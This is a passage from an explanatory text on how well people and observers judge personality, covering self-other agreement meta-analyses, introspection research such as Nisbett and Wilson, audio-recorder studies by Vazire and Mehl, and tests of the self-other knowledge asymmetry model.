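The second meta-analysis compared the target's self-rating with the rating of one observer, with corrections for the same day-to-day noise in both.

**Agreement between the self and one observer**

| Observer | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Openness | Emotional stability | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
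| All | .51 | .50 | .45 | .43 | .39 |
| Family | .61 | .57 | .57 | .54 | .50 |
| Friend | .51 | .51 | .50 | .42 | .39 |
| Housemate or roommate | .48 | .51 | .47 | .40 | .34 |
| Work colleague | .30 | .24 | .27 | .18 | .31 |
| Classmate or similar | .43 | .32 | .15 | .21 | .23 |
| Stranger | .27 | .18 | .16 | .10 | .12 |

Observers agree most easily on extraversion, as expected for such a visible trait. Relatives' ratings of it correlate with the target's self-ratings at .61, and strangers' ratings at .27. For emotional stability, the correlations are .54 and .10, so a stranger's rating of someone's anxiety is barely related to that person's own rating.

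Strangers agree with one another much better than they agree with the target. The correlation between strangers' ratings is .27 on emotional stability and .48 on extraversion. Many of these strangers had watched the same footage, so Kenny's norm and stereotype components may account for much of the difference. Agreement among strangers also depended on the kind of evidence they had. When they saw only someone's possessions, such as a bedroom, a web page or a list of favorite songs, their consensus on openness was .52, compared with .35 when they saw and heard the person. Strangers who had only text agreed least. But Connelly and Ones found that agreement between strangers and targets varied little between studies, whatever the strangers had seen.

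Connelly and Ones also estimated how well a self-rating would agree with the average rating from an unlimited number of observers of the same kind. Averaging removes each observer's lapses in noticing and interpreting, so this average corresponds to perfect detection and utilization. The remaining disagreement comes from what the target lets such observers see and from errors in the self-rating. A single observer's agreement with the self-rating is approximately this estimate multiplied by the square root of the consensus among observers.

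Relatives judging agreeableness and strangers judging emotional stability lose information at different points. For relatives the estimate is .91, and .91 × √.31 is about .51, close to the .50 in the table. As a group, relatives see someone's agreeableness much as she does, but each relative has his own bias. Connelly and Ones suggest that how likable people find someone depends partly on how much they happen to like her. For strangers the estimate is .22, and .22 × √.27 is about .11. Even a large group of perfectly attentive strangers would have little information to judge from. The multiplication follows from how the statistics are defined, so it does not test Funder's model, but it helps show where information is lost.

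### Closeness and contact

Colleagues may see a person every working day, yet they agree with that person's self-ratings only slightly more than strangers do on extraversion (.30 against .27) and conscientiousness (.24 against .18). Their advantage is larger on agreeableness (.31 against .12). The figures for colleagues come from only 6 to 11 samples per trait, but they are far below those for friends and family.

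The likely reason is that colleagues see many hours of the same few kinds of behavior. People don't usually tell colleagues about their self-doubt or their thoughts on art. Religious and political attitudes, which are strongly related to openness, are awkward subjects among people who don't know each other well. An office also constrains behavior fairly strongly, so an anxious accountant and a calm one may both hand in the accounts on Friday. Estimates for unlimited observers support this explanation. On emotional stability, all of someone's colleagues together would agree with her self-rating at about .35, and all of her relatives at about .80, so colleagues are limited mostly by a lack of evidence.

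Colleagues can judge a person accurately even when their ratings agree little with her own. They may know better than she does how she behaves at work, and in Connelly and Ones's third meta-analysis, observers' ratings predicted job performance better than self-ratings did.

Connelly and Ones concluded that intimacy with the target matters more than frequency of contact. Spouses agreed with the target's self-ratings more than parents did on every trait, with correlations of .63 and .45 on extraversion, for example. Parents have usually known the target longest, but they seldom see their grown children among friends and may still be describing the child they remember. Roommates agreed with the target's self-ratings much more than people who only lived in the same dormitory or house, with correlations of .60 versus .15 on openness and .59 versus .32 on conscientiousness.

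Kurtz and Sherker (2003) studied roommates who had not known each other before moving in together. After two weeks, their ratings agreed only modestly with the targets' self-ratings, except on conscientiousness. After fifteen weeks, agreement was about as high as for friends or relatives, and it did not depend on how good the relationship was. Seeing someone in private may therefore be enough for this level of agreement, even without special closeness. Comparisons between spouses, parents and colleagues can't separate the effects of private contact and closeness, because spouses have both.

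More recently, Fliedner and Horstmann (2025), in *Do you understand what I experienced?*, asked 562 participants, in pairs of people close to each other, how they and the other person had perceived major life events. The informants' descriptions followed the targets' own fairly well (a regression slope of .60). Some of this was knowledge of how people in general perceive such events, which Cronbach called stereotype accuracy. When they removed this part, the slope was still .44. Agreement was higher when the two had talked about the event, but not when the informant had been present at it.

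This makes sense if what matters is how the event felt. A friend who stood next to Nadia at her father's funeral saw what everyone there saw, while a friend who talked to her a month later may have learned that she was mostly relieved. But nobody assigned the pairs to talk or not, so people who talk more may also differ in other ways. Talking also passes on any mistakes in the target's own account, which is a small problem for judging feelings and a larger one for judging habits such as interrupting.

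Close informants can also agree with the target because they resemble the target and assume that they do. *Self- and Observer Reports of Personality* (Ashton and Lee, 2025), a review of research on people who know each other well, reports that such people are somewhat similar in openness and in honesty-humility, a trait in the six-factor HEXACO model of personality, an alternative to the Big Five. It also reports that people rate those close to them as being like themselves, which is called assumed similarity. Together, actual and assumed similarity can produce agreement without any observation. Suppose that spouses' self-rated openness correlates .30. If every wife copied her own score when rating her husband, her ratings would still correlate .30 with his self-ratings.

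Ashton and Lee found that self-reports and close observers' reports agreed rather well overall, but somewhat less on honesty-humility and agreeableness, the traits related to cooperation. Connelly and Ones also found the lowest agreement on agreeableness. They first considered that people might hide disagreeable behavior, but because the estimate for an unlimited number of relatives was high, they attributed the low agreement to observers' personal biases instead.

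### How many observers are enough

Averaging is the remedy for personal slants. The formula for the reliability of an average, which the comparison of three friends with one self-report relied on, is the Spearman-Brown formula. Its derivation is short. Let each rating have a variance of 1, of which a share r reflects the view that observers have in common, and the rest, 1 − r, is peculiar to one observer. An average of k observers keeps the common part and reduces the peculiar part to (1 − r)/k, provided that the observers' peculiarities are unrelated. The reliability of the average is the common part divided by the total:

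r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Connelly and Ones applied the Spearman-Brown formula to the uncorrected correlations between observers, since those describe the ratings researchers actually collect. The correlation was highest, about .45, when friends or relatives judged extraversion. Averaging the ratings of five such observers gives a reliability of 5 × .45 / (1 + 4 × .45) = 2.25/2.80, or about .80. At a more typical r of .30, reaching that level takes ten observers, whose average has a reliability of 10 × .30 / (1 + 9 × .30) = 3.00/3.70, or about .81. Few studies of personality can find ten people who know each target well.

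Observers' average rating of a person can be reliable but inaccurate, because the reliability formula treats anything the observers share as signal, including a stereotype. The uncorrected consensus of strangers on emotional stability is .23, so the average of ten strangers' ratings has a reliability of .75. That average would agree with the target's self-rating at about .22 × √.75, or .19, compared with .54 for one spouse's rating.

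Online studies can recruit more informants. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021) collected 1,554 informant reports on 921 people who had taken a free personality survey. Agreement between self-reports and informant reports ranged from .63 to .72 on four of the Big Five traits and was .42 on openness. Agreement between informants was only .29 to .35. Informants also agreed about the target's attractiveness (.37), but not significantly about the target's intelligence.

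Informants agree with the target about twice as well as they agree with one another, which is odd. If the ratings are linked only by the trait, the correlation between the self and one informant can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two informants. Here that limit is at most √.35, or .59. The reported correlation may be above the limit partly because ratings were averaged across about 1.7 informants per target, and partly because the two correlations were adjusted for noise in different ways.

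## What people know about themselves and what distorts it

If informants agree with a target more than they agree with one another, some of what they believe about her may come from what she says about herself. In terms of Funder's model, she has much more information to base that account on than they do. Nadia feels her worry even when she does nothing to show it, knows she intends to ask a colleague to give the presentation, and remembers herself at work, at home and on holiday, while each observer has seen her in only one or two of those places.

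Whether this extra evidence makes people more accurate depends on what they are judging. It probably does for current feelings, as the studies of emotion suggested. Intentions are less reliable, because people tend to rely on them too heavily when predicting their own behavior. The longest dispute is about whether people know why they like someone, choose a product or change their minds.

### Explaining one's own judgments

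Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. They proposed that people who are asked for a reason consider what would plausibly cause such a reaction, using theories that most of their culture shares, and report the answer as if they had observed it in themselves. On this account, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has worked out why people generally enjoy parties, as an outsider could, and used private knowledge only to check that his worst enemies weren't there.

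If this is right, outsiders should be able to explain a person's judgments about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to evaluate an applicant for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. Each woman read a long portfolio with a letter of recommendation and an interview report. The researchers varied five facts independently. Four were in the portfolio, which might or might not mention that the applicant was physically attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the woman was told she would meet the applicant or somebody else.

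The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Nisbett and Bellows measured a fact's real effect by comparing the average ratings of readers who had received it with those of readers who had not. Separate observers, who never saw a portfolio, only answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

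| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Readers correctly reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but observers' guesses were just as good, correlating .98 with the real effects. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost useless, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were drawing on the same theories, which work for intelligence because everyone knows that academic success counts. They also proposed a stricter test of awareness, under which a correct report counts only if it is also more accurate than the report of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

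In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration, 52 passersby in a store judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that their studies could show only that people often can't say what influenced them, even seconds or minutes afterward, and could not show that people are never accurate about their mental processes.

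### What the experiments left open

The correlations in the job-applicant study compare group averages, and each rests on only five points, one per fact. If the five facts are treated as a sample of the many that might influence a rating, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.85 to .91. Each woman also read only one portfolio, so the researchers couldn't tell how the spilled coffee affected her own rating. The study therefore tests something like Cronbach's stereotype accuracy, or knowledge of how people in general react. It can't detect whether someone knows how her own reactions differ, as when a reader finds clumsiness charming and knows that she does.

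Smith and Miller (1978) reanalyzed the study and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. They also objected that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's theory as stated. For example, any correct report could be attributed to a shared theory that happened to fit. Comparing people with observers partly answers this objection, because it would be evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's theory if people regularly explained themselves better than observers could.

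Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that similar answers from participants and observers do not show that participants lack access to their own cognitive processes. A participant might look inward while an observer guesses, and both might be right. They also thought that participants' beliefs about what the experimenter expected could explain much of the data.

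The stocking study has a different problem, according to Newell and Shanks (2014) in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers usually look from left to right. If they compare each pair with the one before and prefer the newer pair when it seems no worse, they will always choose the pair on the far right when the stockings are identical. A shopper who says she chose on quality is then describing her rule correctly, and position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where nobody would say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. The researchers asked shoppers only about position, but they needed to ask about the rule to show that shoppers were unaware of their reasons.

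The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that skeptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This may be right about the stocking study, but readers in the job-applicant study were also wrong, on average, about how much a fact had influenced them.

Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. But people sometimes invent reasons for their choices. In choice-blindness experiments, participants look at photos of two faces and choose the more attractive one, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photo. Most don't notice, and many explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. *People confabulate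 with high confidence* contrasts these results with studies in which people had reasonable access to what drove their decisions.

### Inferring attitudes from behavior

Nisbett and Wilson borrowed part of their argument from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who had written that if people's reports don't differ from those of observers, there is no need to assume "a fount of privileged knowledge" behind them. Bem's self-perception theory, which concerns attitudes, holds that when inner cues are weak or ambiguous, people infer what they think or feel from their behavior and its circumstances, as an observer would. A woman who isn't sure how much she likes opera may notice that she never plays it when she is alone and conclude that she doesn't like it much.

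Bem's theory offers an explanation for well-known experiments in which researchers ask people to write an essay against their own opinion. Those who write it under pressure or for a large payment keep their opinion, while those who believe they chose freely tend to move toward the essay's position. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance attributes the change to discomfort at having acted against one's views for no good reason. Bem's account doesn't require discomfort. The writer sees that she argued for the position without being made to, and infers that she must partly believe it.

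Bem and McConnell (1970) added a question to this experiment. After the essay, they asked people to recall the opinion they had reported a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately. The essay writers' opinions had changed substantially, but they said they had thought the same all along.

In 1973 Goethals and Reckman found the same thing with a more heated subject. They asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, which meant transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who secretly worked for the researchers and argued against them with prepared points. Most of the pro-busing students changed sides. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, reminding them that it would be checked against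 the answers on file. On average, the students who had originally favored busing recalled having opposed it.

Long memory is one of people's main advantages over observers in judging themselves, but in this study it failed within two weeks. A friend who had written down a student's views on busing before the discussion would have known those earlier views better than the student did. However, the students who misremembered had been persuaded to change their minds, and students who had not been through the discussion recalled their opinions well. Bem's theory also applies, by its own terms, only when inner cues are weak, so it does not imply that someone who has hated opera for thirty years must look at her record collection to know it.

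### Reporting how one weighs options

Psychologists have also tested whether people know how much weight they give to different considerations. Researchers estimate these weights from people's judgments of many cases, then compare them with the weights people report. In a 1972 study that Newell and Shanks discuss, the stated and estimated weights of 13 stockbrokers correlated only .34. But people may describe their weights poorly because of how they are asked. Harries and colleagues (2000) had doctors decide whether to prescribe drugs to 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of estimated weights, one of them their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they decide. Doctors included their own chart 48 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

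Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a more thorough test on samples of Americans representative in age, race and gender. Participants made 100 choices between two hypothetical homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterward, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. In another study, people chose between real movies and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

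The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to estimate the weights that person had actually used. For each person, as in the example of Tom and Mary, they then correlated these estimates with the reported weights across the nine attributes. The correlations averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 for movies. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such people the averages were still .75, .82 and .52.

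Participants also had to say whether they had used each of three shortcuts:

- deciding on a single attribute;
- treating every attribute they cared about as equally important;
- noting only which option was better on an attribute, and not by how much.

Between 35 and 47 percent got all three right, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's test, but gave observers much better evidence than a general description. Each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to report that person's weights and shortcuts. The researchers paid only the observers for accuracy, yet the observers' correlations averaged about .63 for homes and .32 for movies, which were .17 and .25 lower than the participants' own. The participants were also 24 to 35 percent more likely than observers to identify every shortcut correctly.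 Decision scientists had not expected participants to be so accurate. The 147 who predicted the participants' average correlation for homes guessed .44 on average, and only three guessed as high as .80.

People's advantage over observers is good evidence that they know something about their choices that isn't visible in the choices themselves, but it doesn't prove that they get it by looking inward. A woman may have known for years that she hates small homes, and her observer, a stranger, would not. Morris and colleagues doubt that this kind of prior knowledge explains the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, and neither were observers who resembled their targets in characteristics such as age and race. But they did not test friends or spouses, who might have the same prior knowledge.

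The results probably differ from those of the job-applicant study in large part because the influences were of different kinds. People choosing from a table of attributes deliberately weigh size against traffic, while few people would think of an upcoming meeting as a reason for liking someone. Morris and colleagues concede that influences may be harder to notice when nobody lists them. Awareness can have gaps even on a simple task. In *Limits on Introspection*, people estimated their response time on each trial, and their estimates closely followed the real times. But when they had to do two tasks at almost the same time, the first task delayed their response to the second, and their estimates left out this delay.

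### Trusting one's own introspections

People's accuracy in the choice studies ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate, so feeling that you know your own mind is weak evidence that you do. The psychologist Emily Pronin called the tendency to trust that feeling in oneself and discount it in others the "introspection illusion". People judge themselves largely by their thoughts and intentions, but judge others largely by their behavior. Even when researchers gave participants detailed reports of other people's introspections, the participants treated them as less reliable than their own introspections.

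Suppose a manager hires eight people, six of them graduates of her old college. She looks for a wish to favor them, finds none, and concludes that she was fair, but her colleagues look at the list and conclude that she wasn't. If a bias works without her noticing it, introspection will not reveal it, and she will sincerely believe that she is less biased than other people. The same trust in introspection may also help explain why college roommates think they know themselves better than their peers know themselves, since they have plenty of evidence from their own thoughts and feelings and give little weight to other people's introspection.

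In 1971 Edward Jones and Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behavior by the situation and other people's behavior by their character, a pattern psychologists call the actor-observer asymmetry. A man who snaps at a waiter blames the long wait, while the people at the next table decide that he is rude. One explanation was that he is looking at the waiter and the clock, while they are looking at him. Early experiments supported the hypothesis, and psychologists long considered it well established.

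Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of about 170 tests published between 1971 and 2004 found practically no overall difference in how much people and observers attributed behavior to the person or the situation. People blamed the situation for their own bad outcomes more than observers did. The pattern reversed for good outcomes, so the two roughly canceled out. Malle also argued that "person or situation" is too crude a choice for intentional acts. People tend to explain their own acts by giving reasons, such as "I left because the film was dull", while observers more often mention what lies behind those reasons, such as personality or upbringing. These findings don't show whose explanations are correct.

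### Wanting a good opinion of oneself, or a familiar one

The reversal for good and bad outcomes looks like self-enhancement, the motive to see oneself favorably. William Swann proposed a different motive, self-verification, the desire to have others see us as we see ourselves, even when that view is negative. A man who thinks he is dull may deflect compliments on his wit, and his friends may eventually stop offering them. Their ratings of him will then agree with his own, whether or not he is dull.

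In *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly (2019) found that people rated themselves about as favorably as informants rated them on the Big Five, with an average difference of −.038 standard deviations across 152 samples. If self-enhancement generally inflated self-ratings but not informants' ratings, self-ratings would have been more favorable on average. The gap was larger when the raters were strangers, and Kim and colleagues suggested this is because people are critical of those they don't know. A researcher who compared self-ratings only with strangers' ratings might therefore mistake the strangers' harshness for self-enhancement.

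This counts against general self-enhancement on the Big Five but is little evidence for or against self-verification, which predicts that self and informants will agree. It also doesn't show that individuals are unbiased. If some people overrate themselves while modest or depressed people underrate themselves, the distortion can average zero even though each of these self-ratings is wrong.

The more distortions vary from person to person, the more they reduce the accuracy of self-ratings. Suppose true scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 1, and each self-rating equals the true score plus an unrelated personal distortion that averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. The average self-rating is then exactly right, but the correlation between self-ratings and true scores is 1/√(1 + s²). This is 1.0 with no distortion, .71 if distortions vary as much as the trait does (s = 1),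 and .45 if they vary twice as much (s = 2).

Real ratings also combine nearly equal averages with large gaps between individual people's self-ratings and their friends' ratings. Connelly and Ones estimated that self-ratings and a friend's ratings of agreeableness correlate .39, after correcting for day-to-day noise. If two sets of ratings have the same average and a standard deviation of 1, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between them is √(2(1 − r)), or about 1.1 standard deviations for a correlation of .39. That is nearly thirty times the average difference that Kim and colleagues found. A person and a friend can therefore disagree substantially about how agreeable the person is, even though people on average rate themselves no higher than their friends do.

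## Which traits and habits the self judges better, and which others do

If a woman and her friend differ by a full standard deviation in how agreeable they rate her, at least one of them is wrong, but their ratings alone can't show which. That requires a record of her behavior that comes from neither of them. Vazire and Mehl made such records for 79 students with an audio recorder.

### Four days of sound

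The students first rated how much they did each of 25 everyday things, from 1 (much less than the average person) to 7 (much more). They also named a close friend, a parent and a romantic partner, or other people who knew them well, and 182 of these people rated the students online on the same items. Nearly half of the informants were friends and almost a third were parents. The researchers averaged the informants' ratings of each student.

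Each student put on a pocket-sized recorder on a Friday, right after rating themselves. It recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes until Tuesday night, and the students could not tell when it was running. They wore it for about 72 percent of their waking hours, which gave an average of 300 usable snippets each. They could erase any snippet before the researchers listened, but they erased fewer than one in 10,000. Vazire writes in the National Humanities Center essay that people forget about the recorder after an hour or two, and mentions dozens of recordings of off-key singing.

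Ten research assistants noted what each student was doing in each snippet, using the snippets before and after it as context. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013), a later analysis of the same recordings, gives the example of a large engine followed by a lecturer's voice, which meant that the student had taken a bus to class. A student's score for a behavior was the percentage of their snippets that contained it. The average student was with other people in 33.5 percent of snippets, on the phone in 4 percent and arguing in 0.2 percent. The researchers dropped four behaviors, including reading, which the assistants could not identify reliably, and sleep, which students took the recorder off for. They also merged time alone with time spent with others, which left 20 behaviors.

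Each figure below is the accuracy correlation between ratings and recorded behavior.

| Behavior | Self | Average of informants | One friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | .55 | .39 | .36 |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 | .26 |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 | .32 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 | .09 |
| Commuting | .27 | .16 | .14 |
| Being with other people | .14 | .36 | .30 |
| Being outdoors | .11 | .05 | .10 |
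| Attending class | .07 | .33 | .26 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 | .22 |
| Average of all 20 behaviors | .26 | .26 | .23 |

On average, the students and their informants were equally accurate. This was not mainly because several informants' ratings were averaged, since a single friend was nearly as accurate (.23). The laypeople Vazire and Mehl surveyed expected people to judge themselves more accurately than others would on almost everything, and by one of the widest margins on talking one-on-one. But the students' own ratings of how much they talked one-on-one did not predict how much they did so in the recordings.

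The students and their informants also knew partly different things. Adding informants' ratings to self-ratings significantly improved the prediction of 7 of the 20 behaviors, and adding self-ratings to informants' ratings also improved 7. Each source raised R² by an average of .04 when added to the other. For music, self-ratings alone correlated .40 with the recordings, informants' ratings .34, and the best combination of the two .46. For attending class, self-ratings added almost nothing to informants' ratings.

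It is harder to explain why students knew so little about their own attendance. They rated themselves against the average person, and a student who goes to every lecture may not realize how many others skip them. Vazire and Mehl also point out that raters may have had different ideas of the average person, which would lower everyone's accuracy.

The study made the task harder for informants than for students in two ways. Many informants were parents or hometown friends who did not see the student during the summer term, when the recording took place. The students also rated themselves just before the recording, so they could have acted in line with their ratings, for instance by calling more friends after describing themselves as sociable. But the informants benefited from averaging, though the benefit seems to have been small.

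### How much the single comparisons can bear

The study was too small to show much about individual behaviors. On average, self-ratings and informants' ratings each correlated about .26 with the recordings and .38 with each other. Given those correlations and a sample of 77, the two accuracy correlations would have to differ by about .24 to be significantly different. The study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference were at least about .35, which is larger than any in the table.

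Only three of the 20 comparisons were significant at the 5 percent level. The students were more accurate about arguing, and the informants were more accurate about attending class and talking one-on-one. The students' lead on watching TV (.55 against .39) was not significant. If neither group had a real advantage and the behaviors were unrelated, three or more significant results would occur about one time in 13.

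The self's clearest advantage was in predicting arguing, but students argued so rarely that the recordings measured it poorly. The average student argued in 0.2 percent of 300 snippets, which is less than one snippet, so a single overheard quarrel could move someone from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. The finding that the self and others are about equally accurate overall is much more secure, because it draws on all 20 behaviors.

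### Two properties of a trait

Vazire and Mehl thought it was too early to explain why accuracy varied between behaviors, but they looked for patterns by having eight assistants rate how desirable, observable and automatic each behavior was. The only significant pattern was that informants were more accurate about desirable behaviors. Observability was unlikely to make a difference, because a microphone could pick up every behavior on the list.

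*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) proposes that whether the self or others judge a trait better depends on two properties of the trait. Observability is how easily others can see the trait in someone's behavior, and evaluativeness is how strongly people regard it as good or bad. Under this self-other knowledge asymmetry (SOKA) model, people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, and others judge them better on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence. Neither has an advantage on traits that are easy to observe and fairly neutral, such as talkativeness.

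Both predictions follow from the formula for distorted ratings. The accuracy of self-ratings is 1/√(1 + s²), where s is the spread of people's distortions of their own scores. A friend's accuracy is 1/√(1 + f²), where f is the spread of friends' errors, so the self is more accurate whenever s is smaller than f. Low observability raises f because the friend has to guess. High evaluativeness raises s because hopes and fears distort people's self-ratings by different amounts. The values below are invented.

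| Trait | s | f | Accuracy of self | Accuracy of friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkativeness (visible, neutral) | 0.5 | 0.5 | .89 | .89 |
| Anxiety (hidden, fairly neutral) | 0.5 | 1.5 | .89 | .55 |
| Intelligence (fairly visible, evaluative) | 1.5 | 0.75 | .55 | .80 |
| Envy (hidden, evaluative) | 1.5 | 1.5 | .55 | .55 |

Friends have biases too, but a bias that all friends share, such as generosity, does not affect the correlation. In her article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire describes self-ratings on evaluative traits as scattered (s in the formula), with some people overestimating themselves and others underestimating themselves. Her explanation, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*, is that admitting a friend isn't brilliant is less threatening than admitting it about oneself.

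The model makes no clear prediction about traits like envy that are both hidden and unflattering, because the first property favors the self's judgment and the second favors other people's. A prediction would require measuring how large each effect is. Neuroticism is a similar case, since few people want to be anxious, but Vazire treats it as mainly a hidden trait.

### The laboratory test

Vazire tested the model on 165 people. Each person rated themselves on 40 traits, and four friends and up to four strangers rated them on the same traits. The participants then did a series of laboratory tasks that gave her a separate measure of each kind of trait.

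Participants took an IQ test and joined a group discussion without a leader, where researchers could see who took charge. To measure anxiety, Vazire used a version of the Trier social stress test, a standard procedure for making people nervous. Each participant stood before a stern experimenter in a cramped room and gave a two-minute speech on what they liked and didn't like about their body. The experimenter had told them that experts would evaluate the speech and that speaking ability predicted success in work and relationships. Coders later watched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth.

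The results fit the model. Self-ratings matched the measures of anxiety and self-esteem better than friends' ratings did, while friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity. Self-ratings and friends' ratings were equally accurate for assertiveness and talkativeness, and strangers judged extraversion about as accurately as either.

Vazire counted a difference of more than .15 between two correlations as substantial, according to *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018). In a sample of 165, with correlations of about the size that Vazire and Mehl found, a difference has to reach roughly .17 to be statistically significant, so a result could meet her standard and still be due to chance. The pattern across several traits is better evidence than any single comparison, but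 it needed to be replicated.

### Repeating the test outside the laboratory

In *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments using a naturalistic behavioral criterion*, Beer and Vazire (2017) again used audio recorders, following 87 people for two days. Coders checked the recordings for signs of each Big Five trait, and the researchers compared these codings with ratings by the participants, informants and strangers. Self-ratings and informants' ratings modestly predicted behavior on most traits, while strangers' ratings predicted it only for extraversion. The results partly supported the SOKA predictions. Because the study recorded people for two days instead of four and had about as few participants as the earlier one, it was better suited to detecting whether a judge was accurate at all than to determining which of two judges was more accurate.

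Vazire also ran a larger project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, to compare self-ratings with the ratings of four informants on neutral behaviors, such as talking, and evaluative ones, such as bragging. The final report, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, describes two studies whose data had all been collected but whose recordings and videos were still being coded. It mentions preliminary signs that people's reports of their moral behavior may be inaccurate, but gives no figures. Its statement that others would judge such behavior better was therefore still a prediction.

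Members of close couples can judge even neuroticism, the trait that the model treats as hidden. Bühler, Scheling and Wrzus (2025), in *Knowing yourself and your partner*, studied 292 people who had recently moved in with a partner. Participants described their own and their partner's general personality and gave up to 50 reports of how they were at particular moments over ten days. The links between general ratings and momentary reports were most robust for conscientiousness and neuroticism. People judged each other more accurately when they were alone together, but satisfied couples were no more accurate than others. These results suggest that how observable a trait is depends on the observer, since neuroticism is hard for a stranger to see but much easier for a live-in partner. However, the momentary reports are themselves ratings, so part of the match may come from what partners tell each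 other.

### Tests on abilities

The most thorough tests of the model come from a group at the University of Graz in Austria. They concern abilities, which researchers can measure with tests instead of by coding behavior. Neubauer and colleagues tested 233 pupils aged about 14 and 215 aged about 18. Each pupil and two randomly chosen classmates estimated that pupil's abilities. The researchers counted self-estimates or classmates' estimates as reasonably accurate if they correlated at least .2 with the test scores. They based their predictions on Vazire's results and on earlier research into how well people estimate their abilities.

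| Ability | Predicted to judge it well | Age 14 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Both | Both | Both |
| Creativity | Classmates only | Both | Both |
| Verbal | Both | Classmates only | Classmates, and pupils to some extent |
| Spatial | Classmates only | Neither | Pupils only |
| Managing other people's emotions | Both | Pupils only | Pupils, and classmates slightly |
| Managing one's own emotions | Pupils only | Pupils only | Pupils only |

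Two of the six predictions held at both ages. The results for creativity contradicted Vazire's finding that friends judge it better than the self does. Pupils could judge their numerical ability, but the younger ones could not judge their verbal ability, so intelligence could not be treated as a single trait.

The procedure favored the pupils. They estimated each ability right after taking the test for it, when they had just found out how hard it was. Their classmates gave estimates at the end of the session and were not especially close to them, averaging about 3.3 on a closeness scale from 1 to 7. But this advantage doesn't explain why pupils judged their numerical ability well and their verbal ability badly. A more likely reason is that pupils learn how good they are at mathematics from school marks, which are hard to dispute. Mathematical ability is evaluative, since it matters a great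 deal to some pupils, but feedback may still keep s small, and the SOKA model has no term for feedback.

In a later study from the group, Hofer, Langmann and colleagues (2022) measured the same six abilities in 175 young adults and collected estimates from the adults themselves, from people who knew them well (informants) and from strangers who had met them on a three-minute speed date. People were the best judges of most of their own abilities, but only informants could judge verbal intelligence and, oddly, only strangers could judge spatial intelligence. Contrary to the model's explanation, accuracy for an ability was not related to how observable it was or how much it mattered to people's self-worth.

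This is the most damaging result for the model so far, because the two properties that are supposed to produce the asymmetry did not account for it. However, the study covered only six abilities and had a small sample, so it could have missed a weak influence. According to Manis (2022), in *Love isn't blind*, romantic partners generally judged each other's abilities about as accurately as they judged their own. The group's summary, in *Believing in one's abilities*, is that verbal intelligence was often a blind spot, that people mostly knew more than others about their emotional abilities, and that both sides had some insight into creativity and numerical ability.

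Results for clinical traits were similarly mixed. *Extending the self-other knowledge asymmetry (SOKA) model to pathological traits* (2023) describes two studies. In the first, students and members of the public rated how observable and how desirable such traits are. The researchers used these ratings to predict when self-reports or informant reports would be more informative about personality disorders, and tested the predictions on 670 students and 158 patients. The predictions were right in 10 of 18 analyses, compared with about nine expected if each had a 50% chance of being right.

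### Whether the measure decides the winner

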